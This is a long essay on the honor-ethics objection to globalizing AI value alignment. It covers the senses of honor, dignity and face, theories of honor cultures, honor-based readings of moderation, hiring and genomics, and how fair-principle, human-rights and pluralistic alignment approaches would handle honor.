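# The honor-ethics objection to globalizing AI value alignment

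## Honor, dignity and face

Value alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human values, which requires deciding which values, and whose. One criticism of the field is that its answers come from a narrow range of societies. Most AI ethics, like most of psychology's research subjects, comes from societies that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Joseph Henrich, a Harvard evolutionary biologist, warned in 2010 research quoted by IT Brief New Zealand against drawing conclusions about human nature from this "particularly thin, and rather unusual, slice of humanity." The honor-ethics objection applies the same worry to honor. In *Honor Ethics*, Husain, Wu and Demetriou (2023) argued that AI ethics would come closer to a global perspective if it also took account of this value.

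### Four senses of one word

"Honor" is an awkward word to base an argument on because people use it for things that conflict. Dan Demetriou, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, Morris, who wrote the 2023 paper with two co-authors, distinguished four senses of the word in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Honour* (2020).

The core sense of honor is prestige, or high standing in the eyes of others. Honor in this sense is a good thing to have, like health or money. Aristotle reported that cultivated people consider it the highest good, but he disagreed because it depends too much on what other people think.

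Social scientists use "cultures of honor" more narrowly, for societies in which people answer insults quickly and violently. In these societies, a man needs a reputation for being hard to victimize, and a woman's honor lies mostly in chastity and bearing children. A man may win honor by stealing his neighbor's cattle as well as by protecting his own. Honor killings are also part of these cultures. Relatives murder a woman to clear the family's name after a sexual transgression, or even after she has been raped. Reports put the number of victims at about 5,000 a year.

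Honor can also mean *honestas*, Cicero's word for integrity, honesty and devotion to duty. In *Honor*, an article for an encyclopedia of heroism, Demetriou (2023) gives the example of Desmond Doss, a conscientious objector who served as an army medic on Okinawa. Doss rescued nearly a hundred infantrymen while wounded, then went home to a farm and didn't boast about it.

The last sense is agonism (from the Greek for "contest"), which is respectful, rule-bound competition for standing between well-matched opponents. Agonists consider cheating the worst offense. Athletes live by this code, and so did many aristocratic warriors. Admiral Nelson, who confessed to coveting glory, put his telescope to his blind eye at Copenhagen so that he would not see the signal forbidding him to fight. Doss would have considered this disobedience a failure of duty.

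So a proposal that AI systems should respect honor is ambiguous unless it specifies which sense of honor it means. Hardly anyone objects to *honestas*. Demetriou expects some readers to doubt that agonism is moral at all, and almost all readers to doubt that cultures of honor are.

### A right that a person can lose

Two definitions of honor recur in the scholarship. For the anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, who studied a Spanish village, honor is a person's worth both in his own eyes and in society's. It begins as a feeling and ends in how others behave: "honor felt becomes honor claimed, and honor claimed becomes honor paid," he wrote in *The code of Honour*. The anthropologist Frank Henderson Stewart defined honor more briefly as a "right to respect."

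Stewart (2000), in *What Is Honor?*, argues that honor is a right to the respect due to an equal. He imagines two German aristocrats of the late nineteenth century alone in a room, where one calls the other a liar. Nobody else hears, so the insulted man's reputation is safe. He is also as honest and brave as before, so his integrity is safe. Yet by the standards of his class he must issue a challenge or forfeit his honor, so honor must be something other than reputation or integrity. The right to respect can rest on different grounds, just as a right to receive $100 can arise from a sale or from a loan. An army officer's right may rest on seniority and a suitor's on faithfulness, which is why the word "honor" sometimes seems to mean rank and sometimes character.

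What Stewart calls personal honor is all or nothing, and people keep it only by following a code. He saw what losing it involves between 1976 and 1982, when he lived for long stretches with a Bedouin tribe in Sinai whose members settled even homicides by customary law. A man there would guarantee someone else's promise by declaring it "in my honor." If the promise was not kept and the guarantor did not make it good, the disappointed party could "blacken his face," for instance by putting up a black flag near a well, where everyone who came for water would ask whose it was.

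In *An Inquiry into Honor*, Longabaugh (2025) argues that the respect a member of an honor group can claim depends on their reputation for keeping the group's code. This account fits the Bedouin case well but the unwitnessed insult rather badly. Demetriou accommodates both cases by suggesting that the audience that matters may be an imagined one, made up of better judges than the people present, much as some comedians pass up easy laughs to impress other comedians. On any of these accounts, honor is a right to respect that depends on conduct and on recognition by others, and a person can lose it.

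Honor also comes in two kinds. Horizontal honor is the equal respect that members of a group in good standing owe one another. In a guild of three shoemakers, Ana, Bruno and Carla, all three may sell in the town market, and each can expect the others to treat her or him as a colleague. Vertical honor is the higher standing a member earns by excelling. Ana has it because she makes the best shoes and the town knows it. Bruno's shoes are the next best and Carla's are the plainest, but Carla has no reason to be ashamed of coming third. If Ana passes off pasteboard soles as leather, however, the guild can expel her, and she then has neither kind of honor. Demetriou's own example is the university, where being an obscure scholar is no disgrace but being a plagiarist is a serious one.

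### Dignity and face

Dignity is worth that every person has equally and cannot lose. Kant grounded it in the capacity for rational self-government, and Christians grounded it in creation by God. On either view, others must still treat Ana as a person even if she owes her customers money or goes to prison. Some modern legal systems give every adult an inalienable right to respect. Because that right is inalienable, Stewart does not count it as personal honor.

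Honor and dignity are closely related. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that Kant was impressed by how little adherents of honor care about material consequences and how stubbornly they insist on their own worth. On that reading, Kantian dignity looks much like horizontal honor in a group that includes everyone and expels no one.

Psychologists have added face to honor and dignity. *The Pursuit of Honor* (Cross and Üskül, 2022) describes a scheme that Leung and Cohen proposed in 2011. It treats each of the three as a cultural logic, a set of shared beliefs, values and practices organized around one theme. Face is the social standing that others grant a person for fulfilling their role and obligations. Societies where face prevails are largely East Asian, and Leung and Cohen sum them up with the words hierarchy, harmony and humility.

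Honor, face and dignity cultures differ in how they expect a man to respond to an insult. In an honor culture, he has to answer it himself, and promptly. In a face culture, he need not, since a quarrel would disturb the harmony he is supposed to protect, and the group or a superior deals with the offender. In a dignity culture, the insult does not lessen his worth, so he can ignore it, and he can go to court if the offender has done him real harm. A modest person in a face culture gains standing when a superior mentions her achievements, whereas an agonist looks for rivals to defeat.

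Scholars disagree about where face stops and honor starts. Demetriou distinguishes them on the grounds that people can have a claim to honor but usually have no claim to face. Handfield and Thrasher (2019), in *Two of a Kind*, treat the norms of face cultures as a kind of honor norm, but note Leung and Cohen's suggestion that hierarchies in face cultures are steeper and more stable. Vocabulary does not reliably separate the two, since the Bedouin Stewart studied used *wijh*, their word for "face," as an everyday synonym for honor. The logics of honor, dignity and face are ideal types, and how well real populations fit them is an empirical question.

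Honor and dignity also go with different emotions. Guilt and anger presuppose a victim. The wrongdoer feels guilty about what she did to someone, and that person, or a sympathetic onlooker, is angry with her. Shame and contempt respond to a failure to meet the standard that goes with one's position, even if there is no victim. A plagiarist who has harmed nobody in particular can still feel shame and attract contempt. It makes sense that these become the main emotions of condemnation where standing is the highest good and a person can really lose it. Someone who feels guilty apologizes or makes amends, but Handfield and Thrasher point out that people typically win back honor by an act of defiance, such as revenge.

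"Replace" is probably too strong, though. Handfield and Thrasher cite cross-cultural evidence that shame is a common reaction to local disapproval, whatever norm the person has broken. Cross and Üskül list anger alongside shame as the distinctive emotions behind responses to honor threats, such as being called a liar. Contempt replaces anger mainly as the attitude toward people who have disgraced themselves.

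### Deterrence or contest

The best-known explanation for honor codes comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, whose 1996 book *Culture of Honor* treats violent retaliation as deterrence. Thieves can drive off a herder's flock overnight, and in the Scottish Highlands the nearest officer of the law might once have been a day's journey away. A herder in that position is safer if everyone believes that he will come after them, whatever the risk to himself. On this account, settlers from the Scottish borderlands carried the habit of retaliation to the American South, and it appears again in cities where people trade in contraband and cannot call the police.

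People who take revenge often lose more than the sheep were worth. *Honor and Violence* (Thrasher and Handfield 2018) explains this with a model that economists devised for price wars. A challenger decides whether to encroach on an incumbent, who then fights or gives way. Most incumbents are weak, so they lose 1 by fighting and nothing by giving way. A few are tough, and for them the losses are reversed. An incumbent whom nobody challenges gains *a*, a number between 0 and 1. The challenger gets *b*, also between 0 and 1, if the incumbent gives way, and *b* − 1 if the incumbent fights. If the chance of a fight is *p*, the challenger's expected payoff is *b* − *p*, so encroaching is worthwhile only when *p* is smaller than *b*.

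A weak incumbent should give way in a single encounter, but repeated encounters change this because challengers cannot see who is tough, and one surrender marks him as weak for good. Suppose each round in which a herder is left alone is worth *a* = 0.4 to him. A weak herder who gives way gets 0 today and 0 in every later round, since everyone now preys on him. If he fights, he loses 1 today, but he comes out ahead if that brings him three quiet rounds, which are worth 1.2. Weak men therefore fight too, until few future encounters remain. Honor, in this model, is "simply the status of not (yet) having been proven weak." The model also explains why feuding families take turns, since only one family at a time has something to prove. Computer simulations in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* are consistent with this, as honor cultures survive in them where authorities are ineffective.

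Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, rejects the deterrence account and argues that honor norms are rules for prestige contests. Demetriou (2013), in *Honor War Theory*, had already described such rules. People deserve a rank only if they won it by a successful challenge. They must challenge those slightly above them whom they think they can defeat, leave those far above alone, accept legitimate challenges from those just below, and never pick on the weak. All fights must be fair. He distinguishes this kind of rank from hierarchy because the team at the top of a league has no power over the team at the bottom, whereas a general can give orders to a private.

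His best evidence is conduct that deterrence doesn't explain. According to the poem *The Battle of Maldon*, the Saxon chieftain Byrhtnoth caught a Viking force at a river in 991 and let it cross before he attacked, because attacking it in the water would have been unfair. He lost the battle and was killed. A leader who only wanted raiders to fear him would have attacked while they were wading. An ancient Chinese chronicle describes a duke who also let his enemy cross, lost, and defended the decision afterward.

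Other evidence favors the deterrence side. Stealing cattle by night is not a fair fight, and a family that kills its own daughter breaks the rule against bullying. Revenge does not explain that killing either, and Thrasher and Handfield classify it separately, under norms of purification. Demetriou concedes that real societies are messy and that the same tribe may massacre one enemy and fight another tournament-style the next day. Most likely, each theory is right about a different sense of "honor", deterrence about "cultures of honor" and contest about agonism.

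The choice of theory affects the dispute about AI. If honor norms are a substitute for absent police, they should weaken as courts improve, and a designer might reasonably see them as a response to bad conditions. Rules of fair contest are harder to dismiss this way, because people in rich, well-policed countries also keep them in sport and scholarship. Demetriou takes their lasting appeal as a sign that there is more than one genuine set of moral principles.

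### Why prestige is zero-sum

The contest view is awkward for agent-neutral consequentialism, one of the main theories in Western ethics. This theory holds that the right act is the one that brings about the most good overall, no matter who receives it. That works for money, since a better stitching machine could make Ana, Bruno and Carla all richer.

If first place is worth 3 points of prestige, second place 2 and third place 1, the total is 6. If Carla improves enough to overtake both the others, she gains 2 points while Ana and Bruno each lose 1, and the total is still 6. The total is the same for all six possible rankings, so an instruction to produce as much prestige as possible gives no reason to prefer any of them. This is why Demetriou's Routledge entry casts doubt on a consequentialist treatment of honor. Bargaining does not help much either. Carla would still make the plainest shoes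 if Ana gave her the medal, and people cannot easily trade prestige or leave it to their heirs.

The argument applies only to vertical honor. All three shoemakers can be in good standing at once, a fourth can join without any of them losing membership, and an expulsion reduces the total. Even for vertical honor, the arithmetic is simplified. Thrasher and Handfield quote the historian William Ian Miller, who found that medieval Icelanders thought the stock of honor was constant at best and probably shrinking. First Things' *Honor and Dame* describes the game as "not exactly" zero-sum, because Achilles wants to outdo Diomedes but also needs him alive to admire him. Linda Rocchi goes further in *F.H. Stewart, Honor (1994)*, her University of Edinburgh review of Stewart's book. She treats the view that honor is violent, masculine, zero-sum competition as an anthropologists' stereotype.

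A consequentialist can also reply that she counts the effects of competing for rank, such as the effort that rivalry inspires or the deaths that dueling causes, and prefers some contests to others on those grounds. She might well set up an annual prize for the guild because it leads to better shoes, but she could not arrange for all three shoemakers to outrank one another.

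## The case made by Wu, Demetriou and Husain

Stephen Wu trained in natural language processing and worked in medical informatics before becoming an associate professor at the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston. He has lived in North Africa since 2019 and heads research at Tibyan AI, a Libyan nongovernmental organization that aims to make AI easier to understand. Rudwan Husain is a researcher in Tripoli, and Demetriou contributed the philosophy of honor. In June 2023 they presented *Honor Ethics* at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The paper is on pages 593 to 602 of the proceedings.

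### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument that Husain and colleagues make is this:

1. The current discussion of AI ethics comes from WEIRD settings.
2. People elsewhere are also stakeholders, because AI systems reach them too.
3. Honor matters widely among those people.
4. So an AI ethics that accounted for honor would come closer to a global ethical perspective.

The claims about where AI ethics comes from and how widely honor matters are empirical. The claim about stakeholders is partly empirical too, since it depends on whether, for example, a moderation system built in California decides what people read in Tripoli. But it is mostly moral, because it assumes that people affected by a system should have a say in how it works. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted moral assumption that a value deserves weight in AI ethics if many of the people affected hold it. Without that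 assumption, designers might have no more reason to accommodate honor than a widespread prejudice, even if honor matters to billions of people.

Recent work supports the claim about WEIRD origins. *Culture in the Code* (2026) reports that alignment with "human" values still often means alignment with Western ones. A survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that the studies it covered neglected non-Western ethical systems, though this may be partly because it included only papers in English.

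The evidence that honor matters widely is more mixed. Handfield and Thrasher discuss a study in which Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked people in eight cultures what makes a person good or bad. People most often named generosity and honesty as good, and deceit, theft and violence as bad. Honor codes often demand honesty and hospitality, so the result gives the premise some support. But most AI ethicists in Boston would probably agree with the same list, and the disapproval of violence counts against the premise if honor means readiness to fight.

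Handfield and Thrasher also cite Emma Buchtel and colleagues, who found that mainland Chinese participants were more likely to call uncivilized behavior immoral than harmful behavior, while Westerners did the opposite. This is good evidence that ideas of morality vary, but it comes from a country where psychologists would expect face to prevail. Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) carried out a more direct test across three world regions in *Are Mediterranean societies “cultures of honor?”*.

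Husain and colleagues concede that honor "already underlies some of the WEIRD discourse on AI ethics." They therefore can't accuse the field of simply ignoring honor, so their complaint is narrower. They argue that some cultural forms of honor raise issues that AI ethicists have overlooked. The concession also helps their case, since a reader who already relies on honor has less reason to dismiss it as foreign.

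Demetriou had made similar arguments before, according to his abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. In a 2013 article, he pointed to many examples of purity reasoning in mainstream academic ethics, though psychologists associate purity with conservatives and non-liberal cultures. In a 2016 essay, he argued that honor has a place in classrooms, courtrooms and democratic debate, and that civil discourse is best understood as fighting honorably for what one believes.

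A reader could accept all this and still doubt that honor in particular needs defending. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, cite the 2023 paper in passing for the point that people disagree about which values AI should follow. They look for a fair way to collect principles from the public rather than defending a particular set. They take people's written statements about how AI should behave, group similar ones, and have a language model summarize each group.

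One of the statements they use ends with "Always be respectful." Someone could write that sentence to mean the respect owed to everyone, or the respect a man has earned and might lose. A method that groups statements by similar wording would probably put both uses together and lose the difference between dignity and honor.

### Content moderation, hiring and genomics

Published guidelines for AI tend to repeat the same few principles, including fairness, transparency and privacy. Husain and colleagues put the word "consensus" in quotation marks when they write about these principles, and they review them from an honor-based perspective. They compare the two approaches in settings such as content moderation, hiring and genomics databases. The cases that follow are illustrations based on the definition of honor as a right to respect that a person can lose.

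Suppose someone posts in a town's online group that a certain family's daughter has been meeting a man in secret. The post contains no slur or threat, and it may even be true, so a moderation system that looks for abuse of an individual could easily let it through. But the post seriously harms the family, including people it doesn't mention, such as a younger sister whose engagement is now in doubt. The damage also depends on who has read the post. If a moderator deletes it after two days, the neighbors still know. The family may care more about a public retraction, which a system designed to remove content doesn't offer.

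Some evidence suggests that people do see insults this way. *Online harassment in majority contexts* (2023) describes a University of Michigan study in which people outside the United States considered online insults more harmful than Americans did, especially when the content damaged a family's reputation. A concern for family reputation would also fit a face culture, so the finding is not specific to honor.

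Respondents in all the countries agreed that sharing sexual photos without consent was the most harmful behavior, but they may have had different reasons. One person may think first of the woman's privacy, and another of what her brothers will do when they find out.

But a platform could not simply adopt family honor as its standard, because the rule that removes the rumor would also let a family take down a daughter's account of how her father beat her.

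A manager might hire a young man because the man's uncle has vouched for him. On the usual understanding of fairness, this is favoritism, and a résumé-screening program would give the uncle's word no weight. From an honor-based perspective, the uncle's word is evidence because he has put his own standing at risk, like the Bedouin who guarantees another man's promise.

Suppose getting a lazy nephew a job is worth 3 to the uncle, and he would lose standing worth 10 if people learned he had lied. If the chance of discovery is *p*, a false recommendation is worth 3 − 10*p* to him, so he gains by lying only if *p* is below 0.3. In a small town *p* is probably much higher than that, so the manager can trust the recommendation. In a large city, where the manager will never meet anyone who knows the family, *p* may be close to zero, which would give him little reason to trust it.

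None of this helps an applicant who has no uncle to hire them. Handfield and Thrasher suggest that honor norms often seem less universal than other moral norms because their function is to help one group compete against another. Most people who write AI guidelines want fairness to cover outsiders too. An agonist would object for a different reason, that the nephew never had to beat anyone to get the job. So "honor" can count for or against the same hire, depending on which sense of the word the designer has in mind.

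Anyone who gives a sample to a genomics database also discloses information about relatives who never agreed to it, because a person shares about half of their variable DNA with a full sibling and about an eighth with a first cousin. Suppose researchers find from the data that a man's great-grandfather was not the son of the ancestor from whom the whole clan claims descent. Dozens of living people could lose standing over a century-old affair, so a consent form that covers only risks to the donor leaves out most of the potential harm.

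An honor-based version of privacy might therefore require the family's consent as well as the donor's. But the family's senior man may well speak for it, and he could then stop his niece from taking part in research on a disease she has inherited.

Transparency can also disgrace a person, as when a lender explains to an applicant, in front of his father, that the system turned him down for unpaid debts.

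A critic could handle most of these cases without mentioning honor, since harm to relatives is still harm and a privacy principle can cover groups as well as individuals. Honor adds an account of which disclosures hurt most, namely those that concern conduct covered by the group's code and reach the people whose recognition counts. A designer could use this account to apply the existing principles better. That is a more modest result than a new set of principles, but it fits the paper's aim of giving honor a place in the discussion.

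### Is honor a morality worth representing?

The argument assumes that a value deserves weight if many affected people hold it. An obvious objection is that people have used honor to justify feuds, killings and the control of women, so perhaps nobody should want AI systems to represent it. Aksoy and Szekely (2025), in *Making Sense of Honor Killings*, begin with the case of Basma, a married woman in Jordan who ran away with another man. Her husband divorced her and she married the other man, but people ostracized and taunted her family for six years, until her 16-year-old brother killed her. Afterward, her sister said the family could hold up their heads again.

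The objection also has a political side. Writers from Thomas Hobbes to Steven Pinker have thought honor cultures dangerous to stable government. In a 2015 article, Demetriou divided this worry into the charges that honor cultures encourage tyranny and that they undermine the rule of law. He used African and Western examples both to motivate the charges and to answer them.

The violence does not always stop where there are police and courts, so a defender cannot blame all of it on weak states. Handfield and Thrasher point out that a father who kills his "too westernized" daughter in suburban Arizona wins no admiration from his neighbors, does nothing for his family's standing and will almost certainly go to prison. They take cases like this as evidence that some people treat the demands of honor as unconditional.

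They nevertheless classify honor as a kind of morality, because its norms help people cooperate. If thieves take a family's sheep, all the shepherds in the family gain when one retaliates, but each would rather someone else take the risk. A norm that makes retaliation a duty overcomes this reluctance.

Their explanation of honor killing is more speculative. They suggest that a family may use the murder to convince other families that its remaining children are chaste and so still marriageable. They add that this "in no way justifies the practice." Their claim is about morality in the descriptive sense, meaning the norms people live by. It responds to the view that honor is not a morality at all, but it gives no reason to build honor into an AI system.

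The philosopher Tamler Sommers offers such a reason in his book *Why Honor Matters* (2018). *notes on honor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarizes his view that the WEIRD minority has adopted an abstract, impartial and unemotional ideal of justice, which is foreign to most people and fits human experience badly. Sommers thinks honor supplies what this ideal lacks. Another reader explains in *Book Review* that Sommers thinks honor requires a group of people who share norms and recognize what each member does. Sommers does not excuse feuds or the subjugation of women. He wants communities to restrain honor so that they keep its solidarity and accountability while limiting its violence.

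Containment requires a standard for deciding what to limit, and an honor code can't easily provide one, since the people who taunted Basma's family were enforcing their own honor code. The standard has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from human rights, which *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats as necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

It may also be hard to keep the attractive parts of honor and drop the rest. Handfield and Thrasher describe an experiment in which Leung and Cohen reminded members of honor cultures of the ideals of retaliation and revenge and gave them a chance to cheat for gain. After the reminder, participants who approved of retaliatory violence were more likely to be honest, while those who disapproved of it were more likely to cheat. If honesty and vengefulness come from the same commitment, a community that gives up revenge could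 also become less honest. One experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, especially since the participants who rejected violence were already at odds with their own culture.

Kwame Anthony Appiah is more hopeful. In his book *The Honor Code*, he argues that practices such as dueling, foot-binding and slavery came to seem reprehensible because ideas of honor changed. According to the Carnegie Council's review, Appiah thinks that honor meets a universal need for recognition, while honor codes vary with time and place.

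One of his examples is the Duke of Wellington, who fought a duel although he was a poor shot, his church forbade it and his death would have hurt his political causes. Since those reasons hadn't stopped Wellington, one more argument was unlikely to stop men like him. Making dueling look ridiculous was more effective. By the same reasoning, Basma's brother would have had much less to gain if the neighbors had despised families that kill their daughters.

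Appiah's argument shows that people can reform an honor code and that honor can motivate the reform, but not that any present code deserves a place in AI. He also chose cases in which the reformers won. His argument even gives designers a reason for caution, because a model trained on what a community writes today may learn its code just before the code changes, and could help preserve the old one by repeating it to millions of users. A designer who took Appiah seriously would want the model's training to cover disagreements within a community, including the views of members who consider honor killing a disgrace.

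Demetriou's 2014 article on honor cultures makes a bolder claim in response to an argument against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them. In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that if realism were true, well-informed and clear-thinking people should tend to agree about morality. Realists usually blame the remaining disagreements on ignorance, bias or confusion.

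Doris and Plakias thought that disputes over honor and violence were hard to explain away like that, and drew on Nisbett and Cohen's research. In one experiment, the researchers wrote to employers across the United States, posing as a job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. They had all read the same account, so the difference seems to lie in their values.

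Demetriou objects that this argument relies heavily on the deterrence theory. If honor norms are just a good adaptation to places without police, Southerners and Northerners may each have values that suit their history, and neither side need be mistaken. On his own contest theory, honor is a genuine moral value, so a realist can say that both sides recognize real values but disagree about which matters more. Handfield and Thrasher don't think the existence of honor cultures settles the matter, but they expect any plausible realism would have to accept that moral requirements sometimes conflict tragically.

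If Doris and Plakias are right in arguing against realism, neither honor nor fairness and transparency as WEIRD guidelines describe them are objectively correct, so AI designers lose one reason to prefer their own list. If Demetriou is right, agonistic honor deserves consideration on its merits, even if few users care about it. That conclusion is strong but covers only a small part of honor. It leaves out honor killing and the concern for family reputation in the moderation and genomics cases, since neither is a contest.

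How much the objection matters depends on what "accounting for" honor means. An AI system could enforce an honor code, treat honor as one interest among several, or understand honor well enough to recognize when it is at stake. Honor killings are an overwhelming reason not to build a system that enforces such codes, but also a reason to build one that understands them. Suppose a young woman tells a chatbot that her brother has found her messages to a man, and asks what she should do. A chatbot that understands what honor means in some families would first ask whether she is safe, whereas one that treats this as an awkward family situation may advise her to talk it through with her parents.

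## Four answers to the question of whose values

A chatbot that can tell when a family's honor is at stake still needs a basis for deciding how much that honor should count. Writers on AI have proposed four broad ways to settle whose values a system should follow, none of them as a reply to Husain and colleagues. The accounts based on fair procedure and human rights came out before the 2023 paper, and the pluralist and decolonial ones concern language models in general. The implications of all four for honor are therefore mostly inferences from their premises.

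### Principles that everyone could accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that AI designers should look for fair principles instead of true ones. Even if a company was sure it had found the true moral theory, many users would still disagree with it, since reasonable people hold different views about how to live and argument rarely settles the matter. If the company built the theory into its AI systems, it would be imposing its morality on those users.

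He takes the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. The parties count as free and equal, keep their own beliefs, and need to agree only on rules for one subject, such as AI. They can accept the same rule for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, a Bedouin guarantor and a Kantian could both want an AI assistant to keep the promises it makes for its user. The guarantor would want this because a broken promise would blacken his face, and he would not have to restate that reason in terms of dignity. The Kantian would want it because a broken promise would wrong the other person.

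One way to find such principles is to look for agreement that already exists. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate, but he is more doubtful about published AI guidelines. Anna Jobin and her colleagues examined 84 of these documents and found that five principles kept recurring. Gabriel objects that a word such as "fairness" can hide deep disagreement, and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing the guidelines. Husain and colleagues made a similar complaint three years later.

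Designers could also ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own social position or moral beliefs. Nobody there could insist that honor is sacred, because they wouldn't know whether they believed it. Each person may turn out to be a man who would rather die than be disgraced, or a woman whose brother would kill her to avoid disgrace, so they would have to consider both what people lose when they are disgraced and what others do to prevent it. Gabriel's other suggestion is a vote, in which the weight given to honor would depend on how much support it won.

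An adherent of honor may object to Gabriel's starting point, which gives a disgraced man the same say as everyone else. Members of an honor group owe equal respect only to those in good standing. Gabriel could answer that people who make rules as equals can still award medals. That answer works for vertical honor, but it won't satisfy someone whose code strips the disgraced of protection as well as standing. Gabriel accepts that a non-liberal society may have its own principles of justice, but thinks designers may have to block oppressive practices "even if these practices command widespread support."

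He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and choose the values afterward. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect as much reward as possible, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximize something. Rights are harder to express this way, and honor is a right to respect. Vertical honor fits even less well because the total amount of it cannot grow. Developers have since begun to train models on written principles, so the mismatch is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2020.

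### Human rights as a shared minimum

Gabriel developed the human rights option with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They propose the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of a baseline that designers can add to in particular places. They want researchers to begin with the people a system harms and the rights at risk, instead of the model's statistical properties.

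According to the Declaration's first article, all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. Because people can lose honor but not dignity, a woman who has disgraced her family keeps her right to life, whatever the family's code requires. The Declaration overrides honor on that question, but people remain free to decide whom to admire, whom to trust with a loan and whom to invite to a wedding. Article 12 even protects people against attacks on their "honour and reputation," and the rumor about a daughter's secret meetings would plausibly count as one. The drafters evidently thought that someone with inalienable dignity could also have honor worth protecting.

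The four authors answer the charge of Western bias with what the political scientist Jack Donnelly calls "relative universality." Donnelly presents human rights as a minimal response to values found across cultures and to the threats that modern institutions pose to human dignity. He does not claim that every culture has always believed in these rights. Delegates from China, Chile, Lebanon and India helped draft the Declaration, and anticolonial movements later used human rights against Western powers.

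This is a good reply to the claim that rights are merely a Western export. It is less helpful with honor violence, where the threat often comes from a brother or an uncle rather than a modern institution. Gabriel noted in 2020 that human rights doctrine applies mainly to relations between states and individuals, so it is unclear how it translates into guidance for an AI system. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by pointing out that individuals and companies have duties too.

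Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher at the University of Vienna, raises a deeper objection in *Three Challenges for a Global AI Ethics*. Cultures that emphasize the community may not consider individual rights especially important, so people can disagree about the idea of a right as well as which rights to list. He also cites work by Rueda and colleagues showing that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Still, he refuses to treat cultural difference as an excuse. He wants cultures to find common ground through dialogue, with human rights as one part of a broader framework, though he doubts that the current political climate allows it.

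Prabhakaran and his co-authors could accept much of this, since they never claimed that rights cover all of ethics. Honor could shape what a system does beyond the minimum that rights require. But the community's claim sometimes conflicts with that minimum, and in those cases their approach gives priority to the individual.

### Representing several views at once

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve several value systems instead of one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a public considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts whichever permitted perspective the user asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

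Suppose developers ask 100 people how a man should respond when someone insults his father in public. Seventy say he should ignore it, and thirty say he should demand an apology. In the usual training method, developers fit a score to each answer so that the gap between scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. A 70–30 split gives "ignore it" a lead of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. If they optimize strongly enough for the score, the model recommends ignoring the insult almost every time, as it would if the other thirty people had not been asked.

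The table shows what would happen if 100 users with the same views as the raters then asked for advice.

| Model | What the 100 users are told | Users who hear the answer they favor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the majority | All hear "ignore it" | 70 |
| Overton | All hear both answers, with reasons | 100, but without a recommendation |
| Steerable | 70 hear "ignore it," 30 hear "demand an apology" | 100, if all of them state their view |
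| Distributional | About 70 hear "ignore it," about 30 "demand an apology," at random | About 58 |

The last figure is 70 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.3 = 58. The distributional model represents the population most faithfully, which makes it well suited to simulating surveys, but it gives individuals worse advice than the majority model because it has no information about which user is asking.

Each form also needs someone to make a moral choice beforehand. If two raters had said that the man should hit the person who insulted his father, the designers of an Overton model would have to decide whether to count that answer as reasonable. Designers of a steerable model have to decide which perspectives users may request. They also risk stereotyping users if the model guesses a user's perspective from his country, since the son of a Sicilian family may well think his father should laugh off the insult. Designers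 of a distributional model have to choose which population it should match, since a view held by thirty percent of people in one city might be held by sixty percent in another.

Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that ordinary alignment training reduces the variety of models' answers. They measured the distance between models' answers and those of survey respondents, with 0 meaning identical. For Google's small model Gemma, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 before alignment to 0.51 after, and most of the other models tested showed the same pattern. These models are now old, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives, which a previous system did by combining several models.

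In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works in and around the field. Among those that met their stricter criteria, they found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. Such a test would matter for honor because members of the same community disagree about what honor requires.

PLURAL, a dataset from Cornell University, is a recent attempt to supply data on different values. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started with a survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries, took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, and kept only the questions about what people ought to do. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the respondent would probably prefer and one they would not. The dataset contains about 500,000 such examples.

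Training on the examples moved a small model's answers closer to the cultural profile of each of the five countries tested, with errors falling by 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose the trained model's answers over the original's about two-thirds of the time, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The evaluators judged which answer was more typical of their country, so their choices reflect perceived norms rather than their own values. The cultural profiles covered nine traits, such as assertiveness and loyalty to one's group, but did not include honor.

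The models trained for different countries also remained much more alike than the countries are. They preserved only about 18 percent of the variation between the national profiles, or 30 percent with another training method. Their answers on gender equality hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training may already have fixed these answers in place, and ask whether changing them would represent the countries faithfully or reproduce harmful bias.

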